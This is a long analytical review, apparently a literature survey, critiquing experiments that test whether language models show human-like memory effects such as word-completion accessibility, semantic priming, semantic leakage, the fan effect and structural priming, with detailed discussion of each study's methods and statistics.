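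The researchers could easily have obtained a baseline by giving each test item after one of the other 15 stories. This is the same idea as Meyer and Schvaneveldt's swapped pairs, and it would have kept the instructions and prompt length nearly the same. A prompt with no story would be less comparable, since a model might handle the letters differently when the prompt contains nothing else.

### The comparison with people

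De Langis and colleagues say that models "roughly align with human patterns" near the event, but they give no human completion rate for comparison. They do compare the models with human data for the judgments about final states and for the causal question. For word completion, they rely on the general finding that people keep open events in working memory, and cite earlier work that used the task to study aspect.

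That earlier work is Schramm and Mensink's *Processing of Aspectual Meanings by Non-Native and Native English Speakers* (2016). It found that aspect affected how available an event was to native English readers for causal inference, and that these readers seemed to store open events "in-focus". Advanced non-native readers apparently did not notice the difference in meaning. The abstract doesn't include completion rates, so we can use it to compare the direction of the human and model results, but it has no figures to compare with the models' 52% or 39%.

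The direction may also differ between readers. In a conference talk, *Differential Processing of Aspectual Meanings by Higher and Lower-Skilled Readers*, Schramm (2015) reported that, contrary to his expectations, lower-skilled readers seemed to recall a cause better during reading if it was in the open form. He suggested that they encode aspect from moment to moment, while more skilled readers build a "good enough" representation of the story.

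If the effect depends on reading skill and on whether the reader is a native speaker, "human-like" needs a more precise definition. A model that ignores verb form would differ from Schramm and Mensink's native readers but might closely resemble their advanced non-native readers. To compare rates, researchers would need people to complete the same items at the same two positions. They would also need a human baseline, because people and models may favour quite different words for D _ _ _ _ _.

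### The case for using the task

De Langis and colleagues chose word completion partly because a language model can easily fill in blanks, while a timed lexical decision task makes little sense for one. To justify reading the completions as a measure of accessibility, they cite two earlier findings that models show priming-like behaviour.

*Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect* (Roberts, Moore and colleagues, 2024) concerns people's tendency to retrieve a fact more slowly when many other facts share its concept. Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024) studied structural priming, the tendency to reuse or expect the grammar of a preceding sentence. Both studies make it more plausible that earlier text affects a model in ways that resemble human memory. But neither involves filling in missing letters, and a model could show both effects even if its completion rates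 were a poor guide to which concepts are active. The studies support the claim that earlier text influences a model, which is hardly in doubt because the model computes every prediction from that text. They offer little evidence on the disputed question of whether that influence reveals the state of a concept.

The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that attention in language models differs fundamentally from human working memory, and they advise readers to interpret the responses with caution. But they conclude from the lower completion rate at the end of the story that models lack the ability to integrate distant causes in the way human memory does, and later that models "tend to lose attention" on the first event. The completion experiment did not measure attention. A lower rate could reflect less attention to Rob's washing, but it could also reflect a change in how the model used what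 it attended to, or a stronger influence from other words near the end.

The researchers' most direct argument for the task concerns a single model. Qwen2-72B did very well on word completion at the late position and also gave relatively human-like answers when asked what caused the surprise ending. They take this agreement as a sign that word completion may be a valuable test for language models. Agreement between different measures is the right kind of evidence, and Koopman and colleagues recommend it for people, but one model provides very little of it.

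Llama-3.1-70B also did well on the causal question, but was not close to humans on word completion. So of the two models that de Langis and colleagues single out on the causal question, one supports the argument and the other counts against it. Even if the two tests were unrelated, there would be an 11/21 (about 52%) chance that at least one of the two models that did well on the causal question would also rank in the top two of the seven on word completion. A correlation across all seven models would be better evidence, though still weak with so few. The researchers found no clear relationship between the models' performance on the structured tests of aspect and on the causal question.

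The same prompt also asked for both measures, and its answer format had the model write its two completed words before its answer about the cause. A model that has just written DISHES has that word in its context when it explains the noise, and may name the dishes as the cause for that reason. The two tests could then agree even if neither measured how active the event had been beforehand. There is some sign that the tasks interfered with each other. The models named the first event as the cause significantly more often when the test item came late, an effect for which the researchers had no hypothesis. Asking the causal question in a new conversation, without any incomplete words, would remove this problem.

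### Later work by the same group

The group has since studied memory in language models more directly, again using 30 prompt variants. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2026), de Langis, Park and colleagues gave instruct versions of the six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models a set of standard working memory tests. Five of the six repeated lists of 50 digits without error, and the sixth scored 99%. People typically manage about seven digits. On a reading test in which the models judged sentences while remembering unrelated words, they scored between 66% and 98%, compared with roughly 48% for people.

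Loss of information is unlikely to explain the earlier decline, because a model that can repeat 50 digits has probably not lost the word "dishes" after a paragraph about Alisha's bad day. The information is still available, in Tulving and Pearlstone's sense, so the lower completion rate must reflect how the model used it.

The models did worse when they had to manipulate what they had read. When they had to repeat lists of 15 digits backwards, scores ranged from zero for Qwen2-7B to 83% for Llama-3.1-70B. They also did worse than people on a card-sorting task in which the rule changes without warning. Completing a fragment falls somewhere between repetition and manipulation. The model has to find a word in the story and check it against the letters and blanks, so a low score could come from failing at either step.

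De Langis and colleagues also tested two models that write out their reasoning before answering, but not on word completion. No known study has repeated the 2025 completion experiment on newer models. The code for the 2026 study is public, and much of what a replication would need already exists, including the method for varying prompts. Testing a reasoning model would add a difficulty, because it could list several words that fit D _ _ _ _ _ before choosing one, which Koopman and colleagues warn against in people.

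## Do related words change what a language model predicts?

In the completion experiment about Rob and the dishes, a model could write DISHES by copying it from the story. Semantic priming experiments prevent this by leaving the target word out of the prime. Most experiments since 2020 have found that a related word changes what a language model predicts, but it is much less clear that the change reveals an active concept. Models learn from text in which "bread" and "butter" often appear close together, so "bread" may make "butter" more probable through this co-occurrence alone, without activating any concept.

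### When a related word helps and when it hurts

In *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020) studied BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. BERT fills a gap using the words on both sides of it, whereas a GPT-style model uses only the earlier words. The researchers put a single word in front of a sentence such as "I want to become a ___" and compared the probability of "pilot" after "airplane" and after "table". Their score, facilitation, is the usual priming score with base-2 logarithms, so a score of 1 means that the target was twice as probable after the related prime as after the unrelated one.

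The words came from the Semantic Priming Project, a database of response times from 768 people. Misra and colleagues used 2,112 sets of a target, a related prime and an unrelated prime, and tried each set in 11 sentences. Ten of these ranged from sentences that many words could complete, such as "He lost the ___ yesterday", to sentences that few could, such as "She opened the door using a ___". The eleventh, "the last word of this sentence is ___", gives no information about the target.

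Related primes helped most in the uninformative sentence and less as the sentences became more constraining. This resembles human semantic priming, which is also more limited in constraining sentences, but some of the pattern may arise because a probability cannot exceed 1. If the sentence alone gives the target a probability of 0.8, a prime can raise the base-2 logarithm of that probability by at most 0.32. If the probability starts at 0.01, the logarithm can rise by up to 6.6.

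This ceiling can't explain why related primes sometimes make the target less probable. After "meteorite", the larger of two BERT models gave "bacon" a probability of 0.78 in "she cooked up some eggs, ___, and toast". After "pork", the probability of "bacon" was at most about 0.03. Misra and colleagues then counted a prime as helpful only if it also made the target more probable than it was without a prime. In sentences where the most expected word had a probability above about 0.7, single-word primes passed this stricter test less than half the time in the smaller model.

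The bacon result is hard to explain with any theory in which a prime gives every related word a fixed boost, whether through spreading activation or a learned link between two words. It makes more sense if the model predicts the missing word from the whole text, because a mention of pork changes which breakfast is likely. The result also reveals a weakness in the measure. Since the probabilities of all possible words add up to 1, a concept can become more active and still be a less probable completion if its competitors gain enough.

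Sometimes the model predicts the prime itself instead of the related target word. In a sentence about a young artist, the prime "drawing" reduced the probability of "painting" from 0.79 to 0.10, because BERT mostly filled the gap with "drawing". Kassner and Schütze (2019) had already used this kind of distraction deliberately in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*. They put a misleading word and a question mark before statements that BERT had completed correctly. In "Birds can ___", BERT gave "fly" a probability of about 0.61 (assuming the paper's log probabilities are natural logarithms). Adding "Talk?" before the statement reduced the probability of "fly" to 0.08 and raised that of "talk" from 0.06 to 0.82.

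BERT initially completed all 7,034 facts in the largest group correctly, so any disturbance could only lower its score. The appropriate baseline is therefore its error rate after a random word, as in "Dinosaurs? Munich is located in ___", which was 22%. BERT got 48% wrong after an incorrect answer of the right kind, such as "Somalia?", and 60% wrong after an incorrect answer it had originally ranked highly, such as "Prussia?". The error rate was still 41% with 20 short neutral sentences between a word like "Prussia?" and the statement.

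Kassner and Schütze assumed that people would ignore the misleading words, but didn't test this. Since the misleading word was usually the wrong answer itself, most of the effect is repetition priming. Their examples also show a few signs of semantic priming. After "Microsoft?", BERT completed "Lexus is owned by ___" with "Microsoft", but "Google" came second, ahead of the correct "Toyota". Without the prime, "Google" was not in the top three. Kassner and Schütze suspected that BERT was matching the text to similar sentences from its training instead of recalling facts, which is close to the co-occurrence reading.

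### Word recognition and word similarity in GPT-3

Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, came closer to the original lexical decision task. They asked a version of GPT-3 whether a sequence of letters could form a word, and put 5, 10 or 15 spaces between the letters to make the question harder. They measured confidence as the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They used 300 target words and introduced the prime in three ways. Each cell below gives the average confidence after an unrelated prime and then after a related one.

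| How the prime appeared | 4-letter targets | 5-letter targets | 6-letter targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a sentence stating that it is a word | 0.56, 0.76 | 0.62, 0.81 | 0.66, 0.81 |
| As the answer to a request for an arbitrary word | 0.78, 0.85 | 0.81, 0.85 | 0.81, 0.85 |
| Alone, followed by a full stop | 0.79, 0.74 | 0.79, 0.78 | 0.78, 0.76 |

The related prime raised confidence by 15 to 20 points in the sentence format but did not raise it when the prime stood alone. In the standalone format, it lowered confidence for four-letter words (p = 0.005), although Shaki and colleagues describe the effect there as absent. The p-values warrant caution because the degrees of freedom imply that the researchers counted six rewordings of each question as separate observations.

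The table also suggests that much of the difference in the sentence format came from the unrelated primes. Confidence after a related prime was similar whether the prime appeared in the sentence or alone. After an unrelated prime, confidence was 12 to 23 points lower in the sentence than alone. The comparison is rough because Shaki and colleagues excluded words that were too easy or too hard, and these differed between formats. If the comparison is right, unrelated words interfered with recognition more than related words helped it. A condition without a prime would test this.

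"Yes" has no special tendency to follow "lime", so co-occurrence between the prime and the answer can't explain the effect, as it could in a sentence-completion task. However, the prompt contains both the prime and the target, so the model can compare them, and finding that they are related may itself make "yes" more probable. This retrospective matching also complicates lexical decision in people. The nonwords in the experiment were strings of consonants, which GPT-3 rejected easily. A better check would be a misspelled relative of the prime, such as LEMAN after LIME. If that also raised the probability of "yes", the model would be responding to the relation rather than recognising a word.

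A model could also link words because they have similar meanings, even if they rarely appear together. Digutsch and Kosinski (2023), in *Overlap in meaning is a stronger predictor of semantic activation in GPT-3*, reported that similarity of meaning mattered more in GPT-3 than in people. This would count against the simplest co-occurrence reading if they had measured priming in GPT-3, but they compared embeddings, which are lists of 1,536 numbers that represent words or phrases. They defined semantic activation as the cosine similarity between two embeddings. "Lime" and "lemon" scored 0.35, while "tourist" and "lemon" scored −0.03. The score is the same in both directions and involves no prime, so it describes how the model arranges words rather than how reading one word changes its prediction of another.

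On this measure, the strength of the association between the words explained 29% of the variation in GPT-3's scores, compared with 3% of the variation in people's response times. For GPT-3, antonyms averaged the 68th percentile and synonyms the 62nd, while words that form phrases, such as "mountain" and "top", were near the 30th. People's scores depended much less on the type of relation.

The comparison is weaker than it looks from these figures. OpenAI intended the embedding model to capture similarity, so the result partly follows from the model's design. The human score also appears to be the raw response time, rather than the difference from the time for the same target after an unrelated prime. The pairs with the lowest human scores include targets such as "characteristic", "misunderstand" and "klutz", which people probably read slowly after any prime, while those with the highest include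 "yes", "leg" and "top". Differences between targets could therefore hide much of the priming in people. Digutsch and Kosinski also assume that antonyms rarely occur together, which is doubtful because writers often mention pros and cons in the same sentence.

### Evidence from newer models

Colombi and Strapparava tested priming in GPT-4o mini. In the 127 pairs for which they recovered the target word's log-probability after both primes, the target was significantly more probable after the related prime. When they filled in the missing values with estimates, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.088). They concluded that priming in the model is fragile, and probably a by-product of training rather than a parallel to conceptual activation in people.

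The published statistics don't support the claim of fragility very well. The researchers used a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the pairs by the size of the difference, adds up the ranks for each direction, and takes the smaller sum as the test statistic. With 250 pairs and no effect, that sum should be around 15,700, so the reported value of 441 would be overwhelming evidence of a difference. A value of 441 would give the reported p = 0.088 if there were about 49 pairs, so either the statistic or the sample size seems to be wrong. For the 127 complete pairs, the reported value is 1,793, against about 4,060 expected by chance. This means about 78% of the total rank sum was in favour of the related prime, which is a fairly large effect.

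The complete pairs are a selected group, though, because in roughly 44 other pairs Colombi and Strapparava recovered the target after only one of the two primes. These may include some of the clearest cases of priming, where only the related prime made the target probable enough to appear in the list. An easy further test would be to count how many of these targets appeared after the related prime. Colombi and Strapparava, Shaki and colleagues, and Digutsch and Kosinski also all took their words from the same database as Misra and colleagues, so the four studies are less independent than they look.

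A language model can give a word a higher probability because it is related to the context, even when the word makes no sense there. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested whether models give a possible event a higher probability than an impossible one. The models did so less reliably when the word that made the event impossible was related to the context. This suggests that relatedness has some influence apart from helping the model predict a sensible sentence, but a learned tendency for words to occur together would have the same result.

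### The fan effect and recall uncertainty

The fan effect comes from John Anderson's 1974 experiments, in which people learned facts that each paired a person with a place. They took longer to recognise or reject a pair if its person or place appeared in more of the facts. The number of facts in which a person or place appears is called its fan.

Roberts and colleagues recreated the experiment with language models. They gave the models a list of 26 such facts, followed by an incomplete sentence such as "According to the list, in the Park, the Doctor is", and measured the probabilities of "present" and "absent". In a separate experiment, they listed about half the members of a category, such as birds, and asked about a particular bird. They replaced the fan with typicality, which is how good an example of a bird people consider it to be.

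Of the six models in the typicality experiment, only Mistral and SOLAR showed a clear effect, and they are not independent because SOLAR was built from Mistral. When an item was absent from the list, the models gave "absent" a lower probability if the item was more typical. With the person–place facts, the probability of "absent" fell as the person's fan increased. The place's fan gave mixed results, and facts that were on the list showed no reliable fan effect. Roberts and colleagues also excluded low-probability answers, using cutoffs between 0.2 and 0.5. They chose these cutoffs after looking at the data, which could affect the correlations.

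They measured uncertainty about whether something was on a list. A model might give "absent" a probability of 0.95 for penguin and 0.80 for robin when neither was listed. Reading about other birds may have made robin more active, so that it resembles a listed item. Or, as in ACT-R, robin may share its activation with so many other birds that the model can't check it reliably. Both explanations fit these probabilities, even though robin is more active than penguin under the first and may be less active under the second.

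The results for listed items make this problem worse. If the measure tracked how active a concept was, there is no obvious reason for it to stop doing so when the concept had just appeared in the prompt. Roberts and colleagues suggest that the effect disappears because the model can look up a listed item and so has little uncertainty. This explanation is reasonable, but it is about how certain the model is of its answer rather than how active the concept is.

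### Semantic leakage

A related word can also influence a model's answer when the researcher has no target word in mind. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a", and the model completed it with "school bus driver". For a man who likes koalas, it gave eucalyptus leaves as his favourite food. They called this semantic leakage, because the meaning of an irrelevant word influences what the model writes. The model can't be copying "eucalyptus", because the word never appears in the prompt.

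They compared each answer with a control answer to the same prompt without the concept, such as "His favorite food is". An automatic similarity measure scored how close each answer was to the concept. A prompt scores 1 if the answer given with the concept in the prompt is closer to the concept than the control answer is, 0 if it is further away, and 0.5 if the two are equally close. The model's Leak-Rate is the average score over all prompts, expressed as a percentage.

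Suppose the control answer is "pizza", which has a similarity of 0.15 to "koalas", and the answer after "He likes koalas" is "eucalyptus leaves", which has a similarity of 0.55. The second answer is closer to "koalas", so this prompt scores 1. If three other prompts score 1, 0 and 0.5, the Leak-Rate is 2.5/4, or 62.5%. If the concept had no influence, either answer would be equally likely to be closer, so the Leak-Rate expected by chance is 50%.

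A Leak-Rate of 75% can mean that the concept influenced only 50% of the answers. If it influenced a share s of them, always in its own direction, and the rest were at chance, the Leak-Rate would be s + (1 − s)/2, which is 75% when s is 50%. The score also does not measure the size of the difference, so an increase in similarity from 0.15 to 0.16 counts as much as one from 0.15 to 0.55.

Gonen and colleagues tested 13 models on 109 prompts and found Leak-Rates between 61% and 86% across three similarity measures. GPT-4o scored 77%, 70% and 85%. The instruct versions of Llama models mostly had higher Leak-Rates than the base versions. On one measure, the smaller Llama 3 scored 70% as a base model and 78% as an instruct model. This may be because instruct models treat everything in a prompt as something the user meant to be relevant.

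Related words influence what people write too. Someone asked to continue a sentence about a man who likes koalas might well mention eucalyptus as a joke. Gonen and colleagues define leakage as an influence stronger than we would expect in natural text, but their Leak-Rate only compares a model's answer with its answer to a shorter prompt. Ordinary stories would probably also score above 50%, because writers seldom mention koalas unless they are relevant to the story.

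Leak-Rate also depends on how similarity is measured. Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, gave the same 109 prompts to four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The 3-billion model had the highest Leak-Rate of the four on one measure, at 83%, and the lowest on another, at 74%. The smallest model tended to leak least overall, but leakage did not rise steadily with size. Smilga observed that the two smallest models often gave the same continuation whatever came before, such as a tree in the yard for houses of four different colours. A low Leak-Rate can therefore mean that a model makes little use of the context.

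A high leakage rate can come from models repeating the prompt. The 3-billion-parameter model completed a sentence about candles on a cake with "tangerine orange", the colour of the icing in the prompt. Models may also repeat more words when they repeat a sentence's structure. Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) found in *Patterns of Priming in Production* that completions that reused the structure of an earlier sentence also shared more of its words and meaning. A cleaner test of leakage would exclude answers that repeat the concept.

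Another possible explanation for leakage is that the model infers what the person is like. Someone who likes yellow might be a little more likely to drive a school bus. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested this with prompts that link the concept to one person and end with a sentence about another, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". They made 246 such prompts and two matching sets in which both sentences concerned the same person. When the people differed, the Leak-Rate stayed above 50% in all nine models, and in four it was higher than when they were the same.

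They found something similar with gender stereotypes. In four base models, they compared the probabilities of words such as "She" and "He" after sentences about an unspecified person. The odds of the stereotyped pronoun were about 2.2 times those after a neutral sentence when the person had direct contact with a gendered concept, such as shopping at a cosmetics store, and about 1.9 times when the person only walked past. Most of the effect therefore came from mentioning the concept, and direct contact added a little more.

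These results are good evidence that leakage doesn't require an inference about the person. Co-occurrence could explain them, since text that mentions cosmetics probably contains more female pronouns than text that mentions hardware, whoever is shopping. An active concept that influences everything the model writes next could also explain them.

Telling a model to keep a concept out of its answer does not remove the concept's influence. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), seven models avoided writing a secret word, but its theme still leaked into their stories. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) likewise found that when a prompt forbade a concept, answers stayed closer to it than when the prompt did not mention it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, adding a decoy concept shifted the leakage to the decoy, and the two never leaked into the same story. If every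 concept in the prompt automatically became active and influenced the text, both should sometimes have appeared together. The researchers in that study think the leakage depends on what the model attends to as it writes.

### Telling co-occurrence from activation

The co-occurrence reading and the activation reading can both be true. A model might learn an internal representation of citrus fruit from word patterns, and that representation might then make "lemon" more probable. The disagreement is over whether a change in the prediction is enough to show that such a representation exists.

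The crudest version of co-occurrence, in which the model adds up how strongly each earlier word is associated with the target, is easier to reject. The bacon example already counts against it. *Strong Prediction* adds evidence from the N400, a brain response that is usually smaller when a word is easier to process. GPT-3's predictions explained the size of this response better than did a word's average similarity to its context, calculated from simpler language statistics. A model's predictions therefore contain more than a sum of associations.

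A model's ability to look back at the prime may explain some of the rest. *Different kinds of cognitive plausibility* (Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues, 2021) compared GPT-2 with a recurrent network, an older kind of model that carries forward a single summary of the text. One test sentence was "It's hard to admit when one is ___". People rarely complete it with either "incorrect" or "lonely", but "incorrect" is related to the usual answer, "wrong", and such words produce a smaller N400. Only GPT-2's predictions reproduced this difference. GPT-2's probabilities also correlated more strongly with how closely a word resembled the earlier text (0.48, compared with 0.20 for the recurrent network).

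Michaelov and colleagues suggest that direct access to earlier words lets each one influence the prediction separately. GPT-2 was also trained on about ten times as much text, so the difference may have other causes. But if Michaelov and colleagues are right, a related word can work much like part of a compound cue, without the target being active beforehand.

Researchers could test the role of co-occurrence more directly by counting how often two words appear together in a model's training text. They could then compare pairs that are similar in meaning but rarely appear together with equally similar pairs that often do. This requires a model whose training text is public. The four studies that used the Semantic Priming Project chose their pairs from human data. Those pairs can't separate the effect of similar meaning from that of co-occurrence, because words that people associate also tend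 to appear together.

An invented word would be a stronger test. A prompt could explain that a "dax" is a small, sour, yellow fruit, and later use "dax" as the prime for "lemon". The two words would not have appeared together in the training text, so a priming effect would have to depend on the meaning given in the prompt. The control prompt should include the same explanation but use a different invented word as the prime, since "sour" and "yellow" could raise the probability of "lemon" on their own.

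Even a clear effect of "dax" would not show whether the model computed something about lemons when it processed "dax" or used the definition only when it reached the gap.

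## Does priming of sentence structure show that concepts are active?

De Langis and colleagues cited structural priming in language models as part of their case for their word-completion task. English speakers commonly describe a gift with either the double-object form ("The woman gave the man the book") or the prepositional form ("The woman gave the book to the man"). After reading one form, people are more likely to use it to describe an unrelated event, such as a guest throwing a pot to a lady.

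A sentence pattern is not a concept like apple, but the comparison is useful because researchers can repeat a pattern without repeating any words. In a model, they usually apply the priming score to a whole target sentence and change only the form of the prime:

log P(target | prime in the same form) − log P(target | prime in the other form).

Whole sentences are very improbable. In the main collection of test sentences, the probability is typically around 10⁻¹⁸, which has a natural logarithm of about −41.4. If the matching prime raises the logarithm to −40.4, the score is 1 and the target is 2.7 times as probable.

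### Primes in the prompt and primes in training

In most experiments, the prime is part of the prompt, but Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019) delivered it through further training. They trained a recurrent network a little more on sentences with one structure, which changed its weights, and then measured how well it predicted new sentences. The network should improve more on sentences with the same structure than on others. According to the summary in *Towards Human Cognition* (2025), their results showed that such networks capture abstract features of language beyond individual words.

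Their measure was perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text badly. Perplexity can drop more on sentences where it starts high. If it falls from 200 to 150 on one sentence and from 100 to 75 on another, both fall by a quarter, but the first drop is twice as large. Prasad and colleagues corrected for this statistically. Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, found that the correction's assumptions did not hold in their own data. They introduced the score above partly to avoid this problem, since it compares the same target sentence after two primes.

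The two methods also correspond to different explanations of structural priming in people. One is that the structure stays active briefly, and the other is that people learn from each sentence and slightly change what they expect. After further training, the prime is no longer in the prompt, so the model can't attend to it. But the effect then comes from a lasting change in the model, like the one that helped people complete ASSASSIN a week after reading it, so it doesn't show that anything was active when the model processed the target.

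### Priming without shared words

Sinclair and colleagues tested 11 models from the GPT-2, DialoGPT and GPT-Neo families with primes in the prompt. In their core set of giving sentences, the prime and the target shared no words, not even "the" or "to", and their nouns and verbs were unrelated in meaning. For example, the target "The professor sent the tea to the band" followed either "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney" or "A pilot bought an attorney a pie". They also tested active and passive sentences, where they could not avoid repeating "by".

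Most models showed some priming for most structures, but only GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL showed it for all four. In GPT-2 Large, the target was more probable after the matching prime in 65% of cases for the prepositional form, 72% for the double-object form, 61% for actives and 81% for passives, compared with the 50% expected if priming had no effect. All further experiments used GPT-2 Large, so their results describe one of the models most susceptible to priming.

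Priming depended partly on whether the prime made sense. After nonsense such as "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate", the effect became negative for actives and the prepositional form, and shrank for the other two structures. People still show structural priming after nonsense sentences. Sentence structure therefore does not seem fully separate from meaning in the model.

Priming also weakened as the prime moved further from the target, and it fell sharply for the giving sentences. The researchers tested this by placing the prime at different positions in a four-sentence context, with fillers such as "you might come". The comparison between positions is fair because the context was always the same length. The amount of priming left at the longest lag is harder to interpret, because the researchers calculated it by subtracting the target's log-probability after a single non-matching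 prime without fillers. The same problem affects their finding that priming grew as they added up to five matching primes. Some of that growth may come from giving the model more short, simple sentences like the target.

### Which shared words matter

*Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair, 2024) extended this work to eight models, including base and instruct versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral. When the prime and target shared no words, only 26% to 38% of items showed priming for both the double-object and prepositional forms. The models mostly favoured the double-object form, whereas people usually show stronger priming for the prepositional form.

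Some of this imbalance comes from how the score works. "The baker gave the lady the cake" and "The baker gave the cake to the lady" begin with the same four words. If a double-object prime makes those words more probable, the increase counts as priming for the double-object form and against the prepositional form. In the chat version of Llama 2, scoring only the words from the fifth onward weakened the correlation between the two forms' scores from −0.76 to −0.52. The most consistent priming appeared at the sixth word, which is "to" in the prepositional form and "the" in the double-object form.

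They then estimated how much different kinds of overlap between prime and target added to this later part of the score.

| Overlap between prime and target | Prepositional form | Double-object form |
|---|---|---|
| Same verb | 1.49 | 1.54 |
| Same articles ("a" or "the") | 1.01 | 1.67 |
| Same preposition | 1.03 | 0.24 |
| Same noun, depending on its position | −0.15 to 0.70 | −0.15 to 0.72 |
| Similar meaning of a noun or verb | 0.01 to 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.17 |

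Jumelet and colleagues conclude that shared words are the strongest predictor of priming, and that function words such as "the" and "to" matter more than content words. The first conclusion fits the table well, but the second needs qualifying, because sharing a verb, which is a content word, had the largest effect for the prepositional form and the second largest for the double-object form.

The exact numbers are less certain than they look. The statistical software reported that neither analysis had converged on a stable solution, and they explained only about a quarter of the variation in priming. Judging by the standard errors, the figures for shared words probably describe the change from no overlap to overlap, while those for similar meaning describe a change of one standard deviation. The last row is therefore not directly comparable with the others, though the gap is large.

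Much of the effect of shared function words could come from repetition. Only the prepositional prime contains "to", so when the target also contains "to", the score includes repetition priming of that word. Both primes contain "the", so its presence alone can't produce a difference. But "the" directly follows a noun only in the double-object prime, as in "the boy the ball", and the model may be repeating that sequence of a noun followed by "the".

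Shared nouns had an equally narrow effect: they raised the probability of the repeated noun and hardly affected the other words. Both primes mention the same nouns, so this increase must depend on where the noun appeared in the prime. If mentioning a cake simply made the concept of cake more active, both primes would do this and the score would not change.

Experiments since the 1980s have found that structural priming in people doesn't depend on repeating function words. Repeating the verb does strengthen it. *The lexical boost in structural priming* (2026) confirmed this in sentences that reversed the usual order of subject and verb, and found no boost from repeating the subject. Like people, models are therefore sensitive to repeated verbs, but they are also sensitive to repeated function words such as "the" and "to".

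*Structural priming in humans and large language models*, a 2026 study by Sinclair, Klimovich-Gray and others cited by Pucci and colleagues, compared people and models directly. It found that models predict human priming less well when the prime and target share function words. For individual sentences, the effect in a model can go in the opposite direction from the effect in people. An average priming effect in both people and models is therefore weak evidence that the same process produces it.

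### Priming in generated sentences

All of these scores are for sentences the researchers chose, which a model might never produce. Pucci, Li and Sinclair tested whether priming also changes what models write, which is closer to a word completion task. They gave seven base models the beginning of a sentence, such as "The student sent the", and let each model finish it. The models were from the Phi, Gemma, EuroLLM and Qwen families and had 1.7 to 9 billion parameters.

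There were four prompt conditions. The first had no earlier sentence, the second had one that did not describe giving, such as "Roger is lucky", and the third had an unrelated sentence about giving. In the fourth, which Pucci and colleagues call coherent, the new sentence began with the last person mentioned in the prime, as in "… gave a toy to a man. The man sent the". The table shows how often the models produced each form, averaged here over the seven models. Unrelated primes are split by whether their form matched.

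| Earlier sentence | Prepositional completions | Double-object completions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 3% |
| Not about giving | 9% | 3% |
| Unrelated, in the other form | 20% | 4% |
| Unrelated, in the same form | 27% | 9% |
| Coherent, in the same form | 33% | 21% |

The matching prime produced the highest rate in every model, so structural priming affects what these models write, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the baseline. Compared with no prime, an unrelated prepositional prime raised prepositional completions by 18 points, and a double-object prime raised them by about 11, even though it had the wrong structure. More than half of the apparent effect could therefore come from reading any sentence about giving, which makes another such sentence more likely. Only the remaining 7 or so points depend on the form of the prime.

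Coherence increased the rate further, especially for double-object completions. Pucci and colleagues interpret this as stronger structural priming, but they compared coherent matching primes with unrelated matching primes. Without coherent primes in the other form, they can't show that the extra effect is structural, because coherence may simply make the model more likely to write about giving. The coherent primes also repeat a noun, so, as they acknowledge, the effect could come from the repeated word rather than the connected story.

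Pucci and colleagues found that completions repeat more of the prime's words when they also repeat its structure, and the difference can be large. In Phi-2's responses to unrelated double-object primes, an average of 14% of the distinct words in the prime and completion appeared in both when the structure matched, compared with 6% when it did not. Some overlap is automatic with prepositional primes, since a completion that copies their structure will often copy "to" as well. That can't explain the double-object result, because the double-object form doesn't use "to". It is still unclear whether reusing the structure encourages the model to reuse words or repeating words leads it to the same structure.

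The rates in the table also depend on an automatic classifier. It agreed with human labels on 86% to 90% of completions, mostly because it recognised sentences that used neither form. For the smaller EuroLLM model, only half of the completions it labelled prepositional were prepositional. Pucci and colleagues also labelled 2,700 completions from three models by hand. Only one of the six comparisons between an unrelated prime and no prime was statistically reliable in this sample. In that comparison, Phi-2's prepositional completions rose from 6% to 22%. None of the comparisons with a sentence that was not about giving was reliable. However, most of the differences were in the expected direction, and the samples may have been too small to detect the effects, with only 100 completions per condition.

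### Abstract structure and active concepts

There is a good argument that structural priming reveals something about a model's internal representations. If "A pilot bought an attorney a pie" makes an unrelated double-object sentence more probable, and the sentences share no words, the model must be responding to something more general than words. *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument using priming between languages, where the prime and target naturally use different words.

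Other results support this. Sinclair and colleagues still found priming when they added phrases such as "with a red bag" to the prime or target, which changes the sequence of word types but keeps the overall structure. Jumelet and colleagues found that repeating the verb also affected the model's noun predictions. After a double-object prime with the same verb, the model assigned a higher probability to the next noun referring to a person, even when no noun was repeated.

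Models also show the inverse frequency effect, in which an unusual prime has more influence than a common one. Simple repetition would not obviously produce this, but learning from prediction errors would, because an unusual sentence produces a larger error. Zhou, Frank and McCoy (*Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, 2024) therefore used the effect to test whether models learn from a prompt in this way, and found that it was stronger in larger models. Jumelet and colleagues point out that a model could also learn the pattern from its training text, because people's own priming leaves it in what they write. The model could then show human-like priming without having the mechanism that causes it in people.

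Together, these findings are fairly strong evidence that models represent sentence structure in a way that doesn't depend entirely on particular words. In Tulving and Pearlstone's terms, though, this is evidence that the structure is available. We can't tell from the priming score whether the structure was active before the target began, or whether the model used the prime only when predicting the word after "the lady".

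The evidence is weaker still for concepts such as apple or pie, because the standard score is designed to remove their influence. "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney" and "A pilot bought an attorney a pie" both mention a pie. If both sentences make the concept pie equally active, its effect cancels out when researchers subtract one log-probability from the other. The score could therefore be large when the concept has completely faded, or zero when it is highly active.

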